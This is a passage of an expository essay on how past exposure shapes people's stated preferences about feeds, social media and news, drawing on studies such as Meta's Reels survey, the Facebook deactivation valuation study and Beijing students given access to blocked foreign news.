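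The feed may work a little like a response scale. People who have watched 50 videos in a session have some idea of what an ordinary video is like, and may judge the next one against it. If so, the videos the recommender has already shown set the standard for judging later ones. The television experiment makes this plausible, but it isn't direct evidence about feeds because it concerned the options on a questionnaire.

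### Meta's survey on Reels

Cunningham and colleagues showed in a 2024 workshop summary that platforms have used survey answers in ranking for some time. Meta's January 2026 account of its Facebook Reels survey gives unusually specific figures for how well such a system works.

Each day Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks the viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. The company says interest depends on sound, production style, mood and motivation as well as topic.

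Meta used the survey answers to check the rules of thumb it had previously used to infer interest from behaviour. When the rules classified a video as a match for someone's interests, the person agreed 48.3% of the time. Meta then trained a model to predict the survey answers.

| Measure | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all classifications that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
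| Precision: share of predicted matches that people called matches | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of people's matches that the system found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These numbers mean little without knowing how often people said that a video matched their interests. Meta doesn't give that share, but it follows from the other figures. Let $m$ be the share of answers that count as matches, $p$ the precision and $r$ the recall. The system makes an error when it misses a match, which happens in a share $m(1-r)$ of cases, or when it predicts a match that isn't there, which happens in a share $mr(1-p)/p$. The total is

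$$1 - \text{accuracy} = m\left(1 + \frac{r}{p} - 2r\right)$$

Both columns of the table give $m \approx 0.39$. Picking videos at random from those in the survey would therefore give a precision of about 39%, only nine percentage points below that of the earlier rules. The rules' overall accuracy was slightly worse than always predicting "no match", which would have been right 61% of the time. The survey model is a real improvement, but more than a third of the matches it predicts are wrong.

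Meta then tested the model on more than 10 million users. Compared with the existing ranking, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement also rose, by 5.2%, so in this case asking people about their interests did not mean giving up clicks and watch time. This is not very surprising, because the model estimates people's survey answers largely from predictions of their behavior.

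### Timelines ranked by what people want to see

On Reels, the survey model is one of many inputs. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied Twitter users' timelines to see what would happen if stated preferences decided the whole ranking.

In their summary of the research for CloudResearch, which recruited the participants, Pandey and Milli say that 806 people took part over two weeks in February 2023, many of them more than once. Each time, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for the person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The person then answered questions about both sets in random order.

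Twitter's algorithm selected more tweets that were angry, partisan or hostile to the other political side. People slightly preferred its choices overall, but they did not prefer the political tweets it picked. The researchers ranked each person's 20 tweets by whether the person had said they would want to see them, and kept the top ten. These timelines contained less anger and partisan hostility than the algorithm's.

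Most of the improvement came from removing tweets by people on the other political side, so the new timelines could reinforce users' existing views. Pandey and Milli point out that users may be happy to see civil tweets from their opponents. The 20 tweets may not have included many civil ones, especially as the engagement algorithm had picked half of them.

The reordering was also hypothetical. Nobody used the new timeline, so the study shows which tweets would rise to the top but not whether people's answers would change once they got used to it. Another of its results suggests that they might, since people reported a worse opinion of the other political side after reading the algorithm's tweets. Someone who has spent years with such a feed may say they don't want to hear from their opponents partly because of how those opponents appeared in it. The study did not test this link, but if it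 exists, a ranking based on stated preferences could preserve the effects of the engagement ranking it replaced.

Kim and colleagues got a different result on political variety. They gave 20 young adults 15 real Facebook posts each and asked them to build an ideal news feed. These feeds had about the same mix of left-wing and right-wing sources as one ranked by engagement, and their top posts came from more trustworthy sources. The order of posts in these feeds differed from the engagement ranking more than a random order would.

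The two studies asked different questions, so this result doesn't contradict the Twitter study. Participants here built a feed for an imaginary person, such as a young activist or a young conservative, after discussing the values that should guide it. The Twitter users said whether they themselves wanted to see a particular tweet. People may recommend balanced news to someone else but skip the other side's posts in their own feed. The researchers had also chosen the 15 posts to cover a range of political views, which made a balanced feed easier to build.

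Kim and colleagues also compared stated and revealed preferences more directly. They measured revealed preferences by giving participants one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They measured stated preferences by showing participants eight similar posts and asking them to divide ten coins among them, giving more to the kinds of content they wanted in their ideal feed. Participants gave more coins to posts from high-quality sources but did not engage more with such posts.

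This measure probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news after giving that type of content one coin or none. But someone with no preference who spread ten coins as evenly as possible over eight posts would give one coin to six of them and two coins to the others. That person could be counted as having a gap without having expressed any wish to avoid low-quality news. The study also kept only people with a gap, which selected for low coin counts on low-quality posts and makes the average difference in coins less impressive.

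The two tasks also differed in time pressure. Someone with a minute to scroll may click on whatever catches their eye, while someone dividing coins can stop to compare. This difference may explain some of the gap between what people say and what they do.

### What weighting cannot correct

People who answer surveys differ from people who ignore them, so Meta weights the answers to correct for both its sampling and nonresponse. The standard method gives each answer a weight of

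$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i q_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the chance that the platform showed the survey and $q_i$ is the estimated chance that this kind of person would answer it. If frequent users are twice as likely to answer as occasional users, each occasional user's answer counts twice as much. This works well if people who answer resemble the people of the same kind who don't. It works less well if, among users with the same habits, the most annoyed ones are also the least likely to answer.

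Even perfect weights would only recover the average answer that all current users would give about the videos the platform shows them, and all of those users have been watching what the platform selected. Weighting changes how much each answer $A_t$ counts, but not the past exposure $E_{t-1}$ that helped form the preference behind it. To correct for exposure by weighting, Meta would need answers from some users who had never seen its recommendations. New users come closest, but they may differ from established users in age and taste, and everything on the feed is still new to them.

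Li and colleagues at Kuaishou treat questionnaire answers as a direct reflection of a user's "true satisfaction" and look for the ranking that maximises it. Their formulation has no term for the effect of the question or of earlier recommendations. Treating satisfaction as fixed is convenient for training a model, but it rules out the possibility that the ranking changes what satisfies users.

Meta's test with 10 million users cannot show whether repeated exposure changes ratings either. The two groups saw different videos, so high ratings could have risen because the videos suited users better or because the users themselves changed. Meta's account contains no data on whether users' answers change over time.

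A platform could measure this drift with groups like these. After several months, it would show both groups the same randomly chosen videos and ask them the same question. Because users were assigned to the groups at random, any difference in average answers beyond noise would come from what the platform had shown them over those months. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, about 9,000 answers from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 points. Meta says it collects thousands of answers every day.

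## Regret reports and stated valuations of social media

A regret report can cover a whole evening of scrolling, whereas a survey card covers one video. A stated valuation is the price a person puts on a month of access to a service. Both seem closer to a reflective preference than a star rating does, because people have to compare what they did, or what they have, with an alternative. But they have to imagine that alternative, and their past use and the wording of the question can both affect how they imagine it.

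### How researchers collect regret

*Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) describes regret as the judgment that another action would have been better. A person can therefore enjoy every video in a session and still regret the session because it kept them up until two in the morning when they have an exam at nine.

In Mozilla's YouTube Regrets project, volunteers installed a browser extension and used it to report videos they wished they had not watched. People who volunteer for this probably already have doubts about YouTube's recommendations, and they are more likely to report a shocking video than a dull one. This method is good for collecting examples, but it can't show how often ordinary viewers feel regret.

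Researchers can also send people a prompt on their phones as soon as an app is closed. This captures dull sessions that people wouldn't otherwise bother to report, but only among those who agree to have their phones monitored. It also misses regret that comes later. A student may enjoy an hour of YouTube and regret it only that evening, when an assignment is still unfinished.

A question asked at the end of the day or the year leaves time for such consequences to appear, but it relies on memory and may draw out a different kind of regret. Ahmed and colleagues cite psychological research finding that people regret their actions more in the short run and their failures to act more in the long run. Someone might wish right after a session that they had skipped the last ten videos, and five years later that they had learned the piano. Both answers can be honest, and a platform's idea of what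 its users want would depend on which one it collected.

### What people regret on their phones

Cho, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Reflect, not Regret*, followed 29 Android users in South Korea for a week. The participants were mostly students and had an average age of 22. Software on their phones recorded which parts of Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and the messaging app KakaoTalk they used. After some sessions, it showed them a timeline of what they had just done and asked them to tap each part they regretted. The participants answered 96% of these prompts, a far higher share than Kuaishou gets for its in-feed questionnaires.

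Participants regretted at least part of 26.5% of the sessions they were asked about. The share was 42% for Instagram, 33% for Facebook, 22% for YouTube and 18% for KakaoTalk. The researchers spread the prompts across apps, times of day and session lengths so that quick message checks would not dominate the sample, so these shares differ slightly from those for all use. Weighting each app by its actual number of sessions lowers the overall figure only slightly, to about 25%. Correcting for session length might change it more.

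In 60% of the regretted sessions, people regretted only some parts. They tended to regret looking at feeds, stories and recommended posts more than sending messages, searching or posting. In interviews, they described opening an app out of habit, finding nothing new and staying anyway. Some had gone to Instagram to search for something and got distracted by the suggested posts on the same screen. Others had meant to watch only one short video before bed. Near the end of long sessions, people mostly regretted looking at recommended material.

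Habitual use did not always lead to regret. One participant opened Facebook's news feed without thinking, but didn't mind when it taught them something. Regret depended partly on the content and on what else the person could have been doing.

The timeline may itself have increased regret, and Cho and colleagues acknowledge that such a summary could do so in the short run. Participants said in the interviews that seeing a breakdown of their use made that use harder to justify. Someone who remembers ten minutes on KakaoTalk as answering messages may discover that they spent most of it on the news tab. The added regret is not necessarily a distortion, since the person has learned something true about their own behaviour. But their answer is not comparable with one they would have given from memory, and a platform could raise or lower its regret figures by showing or hiding the timeline.

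### Time spent and time intended

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether people mainly regret the time they lose to social media. If they did, a platform could estimate regret from watch time without asking. Over a week, 21 adults, most of them undergraduates, rated their regret about a total of 1,445 social media sessions on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 3.46. They also said whether they had spent less or more time than they had intended.

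Regret had a correlation of 0.20 with session length and 0.48 with the gap between intended and actual time. When the researchers included both in one statistical model, the estimated effect of length halved, from 0.36 to 0.18, while that of the gap barely changed, from 0.76 to 0.72. People are therefore more likely to regret a five-minute break that lasts forty minutes than a planned two-hour film night.

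This comparison favours the gap, though. The phone measured the length of each session, but participants reported the gap in the same short survey as their regret, and nobody recorded their intentions before they opened the app. Someone who feels bad about a session may decide afterwards that they never meant to stay so long, which would produce a correlation between the gap and regret even if the original intention had no effect. It would be fairer to ask people before each session how long they planned to stay, although the question might make them leave sooner.

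Ahmed and colleagues cite a study of 86,402 app sessions in which whether people had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit predicted how meaningful and how problematic they found the session, but the session's length did not. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) combined prompts with screenshots from people's phones. According to Ahmed and colleagues' summary, regret was highest when people strayed from the goal that had brought them to the phone, often because of a recommendation.

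Ahmed and colleagues also expected more regret when a session competed with something valuable. Sessions between midnight and 10 a.m. scored about 0.3 points higher on regret, after adjusting for their greater length. Sessions that followed work apps scored 0.18 points higher, but this is weak evidence because the plausible range, −0.09 to 0.42, includes zero.

Only about 20% of the variation in regret came from stable differences between people. The rest came from differences between sessions by the same person, including noise in the ratings. A recommender that treats a regret score as a stable measure of someone's taste may therefore hide cooking videos because the person once watched them when they had a deadline. Regret and meaningfulness were only weakly correlated (−0.18), so people could still find a feed rather pointless even if they don't regret using it.

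### When people think of their use as an addiction

In 2025 Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood published research on how the word "addiction" affects people's view of their own Instagram use. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) reports that they first surveyed 380 American users with an average age of 44. Of these, 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms suggesting a risk of addiction. In everyday speech "addicted" can simply mean doing something more than one would like, so the difference does not prove that people misjudge themselves.

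Anderson and Wood then ran an experiment with another 824 adult users in two groups. Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025) reports that one group reflected on their addiction to Instagram before answering questions about control and guilt, while the other answered the same questions without reflecting first. Techdirt's *The ‘Social Media Addiction’ Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media* adds that the first group had read a US Surgeon General warning that frequent, excessive use is addictive, and that they were exposed to this description for about two minutes.

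The group that thought about addiction felt less in control of their use, blamed both themselves and the platform more, and recalled more failed attempts to cut down. Reading a description for two minutes cannot change how many times a person has already tried to use Instagram less. If the groups were alike at the start, the description must have affected what people remembered or what they counted as a failure.

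The experiment concerned control and blame, so it is indirect evidence about regret. But regret depends on believing that one could have acted differently, so a description that weakens this belief could raise or lower reported regret. A person who feels helpless might regret a session less because they see no alternative, or more because they see it as another symptom.

Only one group reflected on their use, so the effect could come partly from reflection rather than from the word "addiction". Asking a third group to reflect on their Instagram *habit* would separate the two explanations. Either way, the people who thought about their use before answering did so in the terms the researchers had supplied, so reflection did not protect them from the influence of the question.

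Many people come across those terms before a researcher questions them. Between November 2021 and November 2024, Anderson and Wood found 4,383 American news articles that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". They suggest that this coverage leads users to overestimate their addiction. The article counts fit that idea but don't test it, since the researchers did not compare people who had read more such articles with people who had read fewer.

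### Whether regret fades as use becomes a habit

Habituation could lower regret. Someone may be appalled the first time they lose an evening to short videos, but hardly notice by the fiftieth. Similarly, one participant interviewed by Ahmed and colleagues began to ignore a screen-time tool's alerts after seeing them repeatedly.

Regret could also fall because people adjust their intentions. Let $U_t$ be the time a person spends in a session and $I_t$ the time they meant to spend, and suppose that regret rises with the gap

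$$G_t = U_t - I_t$$

A new user who plans to spend 10 minutes on an app and stays for 40 has a gap of 30 minutes between planned and actual use. A year later, they may expect to stay for 40 minutes and plan for it. A platform that tracked regret would then record an improvement because the gap has closed, even though the user spends just as much time on the app and enjoys it no more.

Regret could also grow with repeated use if people's expectations don't fall as quickly as the rewards. Cho and colleagues' participants regretted repeatedly checking an app when it had nothing new to offer, and the more often people check, the less new material there is each time.

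To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to ask the same people about their regret for many months, starting when they join a platform. They would also have to keep asking people who leave, since average regret could otherwise fall simply because the most regretful users had left. Cho and colleagues and Ahmed and colleagues each followed their participants for a single week, which is too short to show how a person's regret changes as a habit forms.

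Asking people the same question repeatedly may also change their answers. One of the models Ahmed and colleagues trained to predict regret from phone data used the day of the study, which suggests that people's answers changed somewhat over the week. Being asked about regret ten times a day could make people more watchful, or make them tap the same number without thinking. A long study would need a comparison group that researchers ask only occasionally.

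### Putting a price on four weeks of Facebook

Regret reports cost people nothing, so there is little to stop them giving a careless or a respectable answer. Economists often prefer a question with money attached. For a service that people already use, they ask for the willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which someone would give it up. (For something people do not have yet, such as access to uncensored news, they can ask how much someone would pay to get it.)

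A person who expects to haggle has a reason to exaggerate. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism removes this reason. The participant states the lowest price they would accept to give up the service, and only then learns the researchers' offer. If the offer is higher than the stated price, the participant gives up the service and receives the full offer. Otherwise, the participant keeps the service and receives no money.

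Suppose that four weeks of Facebook are worth \$80 to Ana. If she says \$80 and the offer is \$102, she leaves Facebook and is \$22 better off. If she says \$120 in the hope of more money, the same \$102 offer is too low and she misses a deal she would have liked. If she says \$50 and the offer is \$60, she has to give up something worth \$80 to her for \$60. With $v$ as the true value, $b$ as the stated price and $p$ as the offer, her gain is

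$$\text{gain} = \begin{cases} p - v & \text{if } p > b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Her stated price $b$ determines whether the deal happens but not how much she receives, so stating her true value is her best choice whatever the offer is. This gives her a reason to be honest, but it doesn't ensure that she knows what Facebook is worth to her.

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) used this mechanism with 2,743 American Facebook users in autumn 2018. All of them first agreed to deactivate their accounts for 24 hours, so that their prices would reflect the value of access and not the nuisance of deactivating. They then stated how much they would need to be paid to stay off Facebook for four weeks. The median price was \$100 and the mean was \$180, after the answers were weighted to resemble the population of Facebook users.

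The researchers offered \$102 to a randomly chosen third of the participants and nothing to almost all the others. They compared the people in these two groups who had named a price below \$102, about 61% of the total. More than 90% of those who received the offer complied, which the researchers confirmed by checking participants' public profile pages several times a day.

### How the price changed after four weeks away

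Allcott and colleagues tested whether time away from Facebook changes what people think it is worth. On 11 October, just after telling participants about their offer, they asked for a second price, for another four weeks off Facebook starting on 8 November. On 8 November, they asked again for the price of those same four weeks. A coin-flip rule decided which of the two answers would count, so participants had a reason to take both seriously.

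Let $W$ be the average price for the second period, with $T$ for the people who had left Facebook and $C$ for the comparison group. The effect of the time away is

$$\Delta = \left(W_T^{\text{Nov}} - W_T^{\text{Oct}}\right) - \left(W_C^{\text{Nov}} - W_C^{\text{Oct}}\right)$$

The second bracket removes any change that would have happened anyway, for example because the midterm election was over. Four weeks without Facebook lowered the price by up to 14%.

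This figure covers only changes that people did not foresee. Suppose Ana expects her interest in Facebook to fade during her first month away, so in October she asks for only \$60 to stay off it for a second month. If she is right, she asks for \$60 again in November. Her month away has changed how much she values Facebook, but her answers add nothing to $\Delta$. The total effect on people's preferences could therefore be larger than the measured one.

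It could also be smaller, because some of the fall might come from the offer shown on the screen. When they gave their October price, the treatment group had just seen an offer of \$102 and the comparison group an offer of \$0. Film ratings move towards a number on the screen, and these prices might too. If the \$102 raised the treatment group's answers in October and its influence had worn off by November, their price would fall relative to the comparison group's even if the month away had made no difference. Allcott and colleagues did not tell participants the range of possible offers, because earlier studies had found that this information affects the prices people state. In their pilot data, answers had also clustered at exactly \$100, which looks more like a convenient round number than a careful valuation.

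People's behavior afterwards is evidence that more than their answers had changed. A week after the experiment ended, 11% of the treatment group still had deactivated accounts, compared with 3% of the comparison group. Eight weeks after that, the figures were 5% and 2.5%. The treatment group also reported spending 12 fewer minutes a day on the Facebook app, a fall of 23%, though that figure may be too high. Among iPhone users, who copied the number from their phones' records, the fall was only 8% and could have been due to chance.

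People who had been away may have learned that they got on well without Facebook, or their habit may have weakened. Either would lower the price they ask to give it up and reduce their later use. *Digital Addiction* (2022), by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, provides more direct evidence of habit. Temporary payments for using social media less had effects that lasted after the payments ended, and people seemed to take little account of how present use would affect future use. If so, the price a regular user states depends partly on past exposure, in a way the user has not noticed.

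### Missing Facebook and being better off without it

About 80% of the treatment group said that deactivation had been good for them. But when Allcott and colleagues asked whether people who spent less time on Facebook would soon realise that they didn't miss it, both groups tended to agree, the treatment group slightly less. On a scale from −5 (disagreement) to 5 (agreement), the treatment group averaged 1.8 and the control group 2.0.

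The difference is small, and the question concerns people in general. The spread of the answers is more informative. After four weeks away, more people strongly agreed and more strongly disagreed. One participant had expected to miss everyone's daily news and "really didn't miss it at all". Another, who spent a lot of time alone, felt cut off. In open-ended answers, the treatment group wrote more about both the good and bad effects of Facebook. People seem to have learned different things from the break, and an average price doesn't show most of that variation.

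An overall index of well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations after people left Facebook, yet they still demanded a good deal of money to stay away for another month. At the average price, four weeks of Facebook would be worth \$31 billion to its American users. A 14% reduction would bring this to about \$27 billion, assuming that the people who had asked for more than \$102 would have lowered their prices by the same proportion. Nobody paid those people to leave, so the experiment cannot show whether they would.

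Allcott and colleagues leave open which measure deserves more weight. People may want things from Facebook that do not make them happier, such as news of a cousin's wedding, or they may overestimate how much they would suffer without it. The timing of the questions may also matter. When participants looked back over four weeks, those who had left Facebook reported being happier by 0.08 standard deviations. When participants were asked by text message how they felt at that moment, the estimated improvements were between 0.01 and 0.06 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. People looking back may notice a slow improvement that they would miss at any one moment, or they may be giving their opinion of quitting Facebook rather than remembering how they felt.

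### When other people leave too

In that experiment, each participant left Facebook while everyone else kept using it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked how the price changes when other people leave too. In the summer of 2023, they surveyed more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok and Instagram, with real money at stake.

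The researchers first asked students the usual question of how much they would need to be paid to leave for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much students would need to be paid to leave if the researchers had recruited two-thirds of their university and were paying all the other participants to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much students would demand, or would pay, to have all participants deactivate, including themselves. The table shows the average answers, with a minus sign where students would pay.

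| What the student puts a price on | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving while everyone else stays | \$55 | \$47 |
| Leaving when the other participants have left | \$39 | \$37 |
| Everyone who takes part leaving together | −\$24 | −\$6 |

On the usual question, 92% of TikTok users and 86% of Instagram users placed a positive value on the service. On the last question, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users gave answers that implied they would be better off if the service did not exist. The same person could want \$55 to leave TikTok and also be willing to pay \$24 for everyone to leave it.

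These answers are consistent, because a price for leaving alone combines two things. It includes how much the student likes being on TikTok and how much they would dislike being the one who isn't. If $V_{\text{on}}$ is the value of using TikTok while others use it, $V_{\text{off}}$ is the value of staying away while others use it, and a world in which nobody uses it counts as zero, then

$$\text{price for leaving alone} = V_{\text{on}} - V_{\text{off}}$$

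For TikTok, the price is \$55 and $V_{\text{on}}$ is −\$24, so $V_{\text{off}}$ must be −\$79. The average student feared being left out of TikTok more than they valued it. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users why they stayed, fear of missing out was the most common reason.

The middle row of the table is harder to interpret. With the other participants gone, students still wanted \$39 to leave TikTok, although they would pay to have the whole group leave. Bursztyn and colleagues link this to research on the pleasure of having what others lack. But TikTok would still have videos from people outside the group, so a student might like watching strangers and dislike the pressure to keep up with classmates.

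Students seem to have taken the idea of a mass departure seriously. In the Instagram survey, they put its chance at about 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely gave even more negative values. The researchers also asked about map apps, to check whether students would pay to remove any digital product when the question took this form. Students gave maps a large positive value. This rules out a general dislike of technology companies as the explanation, but not disapproval of TikTok in particular. A student who thinks TikTok is bad for other people might pay to remove it for their sake, but would have no such reason to remove maps.

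The questions describe different situations, and students could reasonably want different things in each, so the difference between these prices is not a framing effect. But the difference limits what a platform can infer from the usual valuation, which depends on how many other people use the service as well as on what the person has watched. When an app spreads through a university, the payment each student would demand to leave can rise even if nobody enjoys the videos more than before.

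## Demand for news after a period of paid exposure

When people deactivate Facebook, they put a price on something they have used for years. Researchers can also ask people how much they want something they have hardly seen. News is suited to this because most people know of news sources they never read. In two experiments, researchers paid people to use such a source for a while and then observed whether they wanted more of it.

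### Beijing students and the blocked internet

The Chinese government blocks many foreign news sites, including those of the BBC and the *New York Times*, with a filtering system called the Great Firewall. People can get round it with tools that disguise or redirect their internet traffic. For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) gave university students in Beijing such a tool to see whether they would use it to read blocked news. The 2018 draft contains the detailed figures, and the final version in the *American Economic Review* (Chen and Yang, 2019) reports the same main findings.

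The two economists recruited 1,807 undergraduates in November 2015. They set aside 331 who already used a tool of this kind and randomly divided the other 1,476 into four groups. One group of 313 received free access for 18 months, and another of 650 received free access and encouragement to read foreign news. A third group of 328 received the encouragement but no tool, so they could not open the sites it described. The remaining 185 received neither.

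The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two months, students received newsletters that described blocked websites and showed how differently foreign and domestic outlets covered the same events. For the next two, they received four quizzes with answers on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition, such as the share of China's groundwater that was polluted. Each correct answer earned \$2.50, up to a total of \$10.

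The table compares the two groups that had the tool. The browsing figures cover the 13 months after the encouragement ended, and students who never set up the tool count as zero.

| | Free access only | Free access and encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Students who set up the tool | 55% | 68% |
| Minutes a week on all foreign websites | 220 | 223 |
| Minutes a week on the *New York Times* | 0.5 | 3.9 |
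| Minutes a week on Wikipedia | 0.4 | 3.8 |

Free access alone had little effect on news reading. Nearly half the students given only free access never set up the tool, although 86% of those who won a free video-streaming account at the same time activated it within a week. Those who used the tool spent their time on sites such as Google and YouTube. The encouraged students spent no more time on foreign websites overall, but they kept reading the *New York Times* for more than a year after the payments ended. They read it for only four minutes a week, but the paper's American subscribers also averaged just 12.9 minutes.

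The newsletters made little difference on their own, and reading rose only when the paid quizzes began. This seems to conflict with Yang's remark, quoted by the American Economic Association, that "We need to tell people where to look," since the newsletters had already done that. But every encouraged student received them before the quizzes, so the experiment can't show whether the quizzes would have worked as well without them.

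The encouraged students also read more when domestic outlets were leaving more out. Their time on the *New York Times* was 157% above its average in the week when the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth, became news, and 180% above average in the week when Donald Trump and the president of Taiwan spoke by telephone. The share of students who visited regularly changed much less. Habit may explain why they kept opening the site, but it explains less well why they stayed longer in those weeks.

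### Prices, trust and renewals

Chen and Yang asked students what they would pay for a month of access, using the same kind of incentive for honesty as in the Facebook experiment. Among the encouraged students with access, the amount rose by \$1.05 a month, or 34%. This closed roughly half the initial gap between them and students who already used such tools.

These students also came to trust foreign outlets more and domestic ones less. Over the 18 months, they raised their estimates of how much extra they would learn from a foreign report after reading a domestic report of the same event, while the control group continued to think that foreign outlets added little. On an index that combines all the media questions, including reading habits and purchases as well as trust and valuation, they ended 1.27 standard deviations above the control group, compared with 0.22 for students with access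 alone.

The students who received encouragement but no tool help test whether the researchers had simply signalled which answers they wanted. They saw the same material but scored only 0.13 standard deviations above the control group, so the changed answers seem to come mainly from reading the news. Chen and Yang accept that the quiz money could still have had some influence.

Fear does not seem to have distorted the answers much either. When the researchers asked half the sample directly, 68.9% said they did not completely trust the central government. For the other half, they used a method that conceals each person's answer, and the estimate was 69.7%.

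When the free subscriptions ended in April 2017, Chen and Yang offered to renew them for \$4.50 a month. About 23% of the encouraged students paid, compared with fewer than 1% of the students who had never had the tool. Including those who planned to buy a different tool, 52% of the encouraged students were likely to keep their access.

Only part of this was demand for news. Nearly 21% of the students with access alone also intended to renew, presumably for Google, social media and entertainment, since they had read almost no foreign news. Both groups had used the same tool, so the difference between their figures is a better guide to demand for news than either figure alone.

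### Why a free source can go untried

Chen and Yang explain these results with a one-armed bandit, a model of the choice between a familiar option and one whose payoff is unknown. A student who reads only domestic news gets no evidence about foreign news, so a low opinion of it goes uncorrected.

A simplified version shows how this can happen even when the source is free. Suppose one evening is enough to tell whether a foreign site is worth reading regularly. Let $p$ be the chance a student gives to its being worthwhile, $G$ the total gain over the following weeks if it is, and $L$ the cost of a wasted evening if it isn't. The student should try the site if

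$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

If $G$ is 50 and $L$ is 3 (both made-up values), the student should try it whenever $p$ exceeds about 6%. A student who puts the chance at 3% will never try it, and would give the same low estimate in a survey a year later.

The low threshold makes this explanation harder to accept. More than 99% of the students knew that China censored the internet, and it would be odd if people who knew this thought foreign news so unlikely to be worth one evening. Perhaps one evening is too little to judge by, or students don't think so carefully about what to read. Chen and Yang also mention procrastination in setting up the tool, the one-time mental effort of approaching an unfamiliar source, and habit.

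The researchers conclude that students had underestimated foreign news. This depends on their stated assumption that reading it made the students' beliefs about it more accurate. The quizzes did not represent the newspaper fairly, because the researchers chose somewhat negative stories about China that would be hard to find in domestic news. However, students then read whatever they liked for 13 months, which gave them time to correct an overly favorable first impression of the newspaper.

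At the end of the experiment, the encouraged students with access answered 0.9 more questions correctly out of seven on recent events that domestic outlets had censored. But their forecast of the main Shanghai share index was less accurate than that of the other students, who had read less foreign news. They predicted that the index would end 2017 at 3,046, about 317 points lower than the others did, and it closed at 3,307. One year of share prices proves little about anyone's judgment, but the result illustrates that beliefs can change a great deal without becoming more accurate.

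### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

An American experiment involved much more exposure. In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) studied regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative television channel. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, they offered 304 of these viewers \$15 an hour to watch CNN instead during September 2020, while another 459 carried on as before. The paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week.

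The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact reported that, after four weeks, the paid viewers believed less misinformation about Joe Biden, knew more about Trump's positions and had changed their views on some issues. They were also more aware that a channel sets an agenda by choosing which topics to cover. Broockman and Kalla attribute part of the effect to partisan coverage filtering, in which a channel reports the facts that favour its side and leaves out others.

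The Fox viewers who had been paid to watch CNN went back to Fox once the study ended, the Columbia Journalism Review reports. Kalla explained in a television interview that viewers "don't want to engage in that hard work" of watching both sides. They had learned from CNN but had not come to want to watch it. Returning to Fox would probably also weaken what they had learned, because Fox again supplied most of their news. A preference shift has to last, so answers given at the end of four paid weeks are not enough to establish one.

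The amount of exposure cannot explain why the students kept reading the *New York Times* and the Fox viewers stopped watching CNN. The Fox viewers watched CNN for 5.8 hours a week, about 60 times as long as the students read the *Times* during the paid quizzes, and earned about \$87 a week for it.

The scarcity of the information is a more promising explanation. The *New York Times* gave students in Beijing stories that domestic outlets could not print. They did not start reading other foreign news sites regularly, presumably because a second source would have added little. Fox viewers, by contrast, could have watched CNN at any time. But scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because coverage filtering meant that CNN also offered them news that Fox had left out. Kalla said that both networks omitted news, and that Fox had covered the Abraham Accords, a set of agreements between Israel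 and Arab states, about fifteen times as much as CNN.

Novelty may matter more than scarcity. Chen and Yang excluded students who already used the tools, so their participants had little experience of foreign news and no habit of reading it. Broockman and Kalla, by contrast, recruited regular Fox viewers. In *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption* (2025), Broockman and Kalla argue that nonpolitical features of a channel can attract viewers, who then form a habit of watching it even if they don't fully share its slant. A viewer who likes a Fox presenter's manner may accept that CNN is right about the pandemic and still go back to Fox.

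The Fox viewers also had to watch CNN in place of Fox in the evenings, whereas the students spent only a few minutes a week on the *New York Times*, and most still got their news mainly from domestic outlets. The contrast between the two experiments' results is therefore smaller than it looks. A student in Beijing who kept reading the *Times* for four minutes a week would count as evidence of lasting demand, but a Fox viewer who returned to Fox and kept reading CNN's website for the same amount of time would seem to have reverted.

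### An answer given before exposure is not neutral

The students surveyed in November 2015 had formed their low opinion of foreign news in a country that blocked it. Their first answer depended on their preference at the time, $P_0$, which years of restricted news, $E_{-1}$, had already helped to form. If the censors had cited the students' lack of interest as a reason for keeping the sites blocked, they would have been citing something the blocking had helped to cause.

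A control group cannot show what people would want if no one had selected their news, and it isn't clear that such a preference exists. Comparing students who read foreign news with students who didn't shows only the effect of one history of exposure relative to another. The students' later answers also reflect a history of exposure, which began with quizzes about pollution and labour unrest. The data cannot settle whether people's approval of their new views should carry more weight than their earlier indifference, because that is a philosophical question.

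People misjudge unfamiliar sources even without censorship. Kagalwala and co-authors found that Americans were hostile to news outlets they associated with the other party, although web-browsing records showed that they rarely visited them. In three survey experiments, reading neutral or nonpolitical stories from such outlets reduced this hostility, so people's first ratings were partly judgments of a stereotype.

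The same caution applies to a feed. If someone who has never seen a woodworking video tells a platform that they aren't interested in woodworking, they may dislike it or just be unfamiliar with it. The platform could find out by showing a few such videos to a random sample of these people and asking again, but their new answers would depend on which videos it picked.

### Did the students learn, or come to value something new?

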